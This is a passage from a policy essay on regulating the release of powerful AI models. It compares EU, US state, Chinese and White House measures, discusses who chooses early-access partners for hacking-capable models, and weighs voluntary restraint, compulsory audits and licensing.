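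| June executive order | Framework finished in August 2026 | No | No | Only if the developer agrees |
| China's draft export controls | Proposed in October 2026 | Unclear | They would ban some exports | They would limit access from abroad |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | No | No | No |

The EU has the broadest testing powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so it might act too late to stop open weights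 from spreading. A developer can also avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe, which would leave European defenders without it.

California has made part of self-governance a legal duty. Its law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change, and $1 million is a small penalty for a company with billions of dollars in sales.

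New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that takes effect in January is closer to California's law and relies on disclosure. Neither state's law would have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview unless the company's own framework did.

If China's draft counts publishing weights for worldwide download as exporting them, it could slow the spread of dangerous open models more than any American rule. It could also leave foreign defenders without models that Chinese users still have.

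The White House accord gives the government no new power to punish a company that breaks its promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Officials could still use export controls against such a company, but those controls were not written to enforce audits.

### Who chooses the partners

When the US government approved the first users of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it also decided who would have to wait. Semafor reported that European officials and other American allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Organisations in these allied countries run much of the same software as American ones, and attackers can reach them just as easily. An unpatched flaw in a European hospital's software can also give an intruder a way into the hospital's American suppliers.

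The government had a reason for caution. American officials had reportedly worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company with close links to China. Such a company may be an important defender, but a hostile state may also get the model through it. These cases need individual judgement, with clear grounds for decisions and a right of appeal, rather than a blanket exclusion of foreigners.

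The June order mentioned rural hospitals and local utilities, but the government did not publish its criteria for choosing partners. Small organisations and open-source maintainers could not know whether to apply or what to prove. Large companies that already dealt with federal agencies had a much better chance of getting a place, even though a few volunteers write some of the software that everyone depends on.

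Early access also has commercial value. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship, improved on earlier models in programming and office work as well as hacking. Its first 20 or so customers could use it for nearly two weeks before their competitors could buy it. OpenAI did not name them in June, so outsiders could not check how many had access because they protect important systems. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees in Washington were deciding "who's in and who's out" without a law or oversight.

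The companies closest to the process can also influence its rules. Amazon tests Anthropic's models, invests in the company and supplies its computing. It alerted the government to the jailbreak and is now helping Anthropic write a standard for judging future jailbreaks. Amazon's expertise is useful, but a small developer could reasonably fear a standard that suits large developers. Anthropic has invited other companies to take part.

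OpenAI's objection to government approval is strongest for a general product like Sol, because officials have no special knowledge of which banks or software firms would benefit most from it. But developers can also favour some applicants over others, and those they reject cannot appeal to an independent body. Government approval could be fairer if the government published its reasons and allowed appeals, but in June it did neither.

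The government also has its own interests. The NSA would decide which models need review, and it may want to use the same models to break into foreign networks. A spy agency that finds a new way to attack software has some reason to keep it secret rather than help fix it. The order protects developers' confidential information but does not require the NSA to share the flaws it finds while testing. An agency responsible mainly for defence would be a better choice for ranking partners.

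### The case for leaving it to developers

Supporters of voluntary restraint can point out that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld a dangerous model, chose partners and started repairs before any government had a procedure for any of this. The executive order came eight weeks later, and the framework followed two months after that.

Safety testing is still weak, which is another reason to be cautious about law. Semafor compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe through decades of new regulation and advances in science and technology. If nobody can yet measure whether a model is safe, a licence might certify little more than that the model passed tests that will soon be out of date. Kessler also told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

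These arguments are convincing when applied to a careful developer that runs its model on its own servers, but much weaker for the industry as a whole, because attackers can use the least careful developer's model. The comparison with early aviation is also less reassuring because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its first serious misuse. A plane crash usually harmed only the people on board and nearby, and engineers could then fix the design.

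American developers' voluntary behaviour has also become harder to judge. Since June, each of them has known that the Commerce Department might shut down a model, so good behaviour since then may be a response to that threat.

### The case for compulsory audits

Under compulsory audits, the law would require each developer to publish its rules for dangerous models and let independent evaluators check whether it followed them. Evaluators would have access like METR's at Anthropic, but the developer could not withdraw it. A public authority would receive the evaluators' findings and could punish developers for making false statements or breaking their rules. The developer would still decide when to release a model and to whom.

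This would directly address two weaknesses of voluntary promises, the low chance of detection (q) and the lack of a penalty (S). It would also use expertise that governments find hard to hire. Because officials would not decide who could buy a model, they would have fewer chances to reward friends or punish critics. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill that De Mooy discusses, would combine independent audits with transparency rules and security testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, also calls for verifiable evidence in place of faith in institutions.

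Audits can easily become a formality, as the record of certification under Responsible Care suggests. To prevent this, the law would need to set minimum rules, such as requiring developers to test models without safeguards and to restrict models that can break into hardened systems by themselves. Even then, an audit comes too late if it finds a violation after the developer has published the weights.

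### The case for a licence

A licensing requirement would let a public authority refuse to allow a release. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's letter, but Z.AI could not have withdrawn GLM-5.3 after publishing its weights, even if ordered to. The power to block a release in advance is therefore most valuable for open-weight models.

The people at risk can also claim a say in the decision. Most have no contract with the developer and no vote on its board, but a public authority can weigh their losses directly. A licensing requirement also binds companies that made no voluntary commitment, at least within the country's borders.

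On the day it lost Fable 5, Anthropic repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. In September OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules. Both companies might benefit from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to meet, so their support does not prove that a licence would serve the public. Still, Anthropic was asking for a power that the government could use against Anthropic's own products.

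The table compares the three approaches.

| | Voluntary restraint | Compulsory audit | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days | Release need not wait for the audit | Weeks or months, unless the law sets a deadline |
| Expertise | The developer's own staff | Independent evaluators, if there are enough of them | Government staff, probably with outside help |
| Coverage | Companies that choose to take part | Every developer the law can reach | Every developer the law can reach, before it releases a model |
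| Accountability | Mostly public criticism | Regular evidence, with penalties for violations | Officials answer for each decision, if they publish their reasons |
| Risk of political abuse | Low on paper, though informal pressure remains | Fairly low | High, unless the law limits officials' discretion |

None of the three would bind a Chinese developer that publishes weights from China, unless China adopted similar rules. A narrow threshold can also leave gaps, because a cheaper model with open weights can be more dangerous in practice than a stronger one behind filters. People familiar with the American framework told Politico that it would cover only the strongest US models and exempt cheaper ones.

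Opponents of licensing can cite June to show what can happen when officials have the power to block a model. Supporters can reply that Anthropic had none of the protections a good law would provide. It received no written technical reasons, the government had not published a threshold, and there was no deadline for a decision. Better rules could fix all three problems. For instance, a release could go ahead automatically after 30 days unless the agency gave written reasons for stopping it, which a court could review quickly.

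This reply is persuasive only if officials respect the limits of the law. On 2 June the administration said it was not making approval compulsory, but by the end of the month it was publicly approving models, partly by stretching an export law that may not apply to hosted AI. A government willing to do that might stretch a licensing law too. But it could still send another letter like Lutnick's without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one does not remove the risk of abuse.

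One way to reduce the risk is to separate the power to stop a general release from the power to choose customers. An agency could rule that a model is too dangerous for general release, and the developer could then give access to any organisation that met published criteria. Officials would still judge the model's danger, but they would have much less opportunity to decide which companies profited from it.
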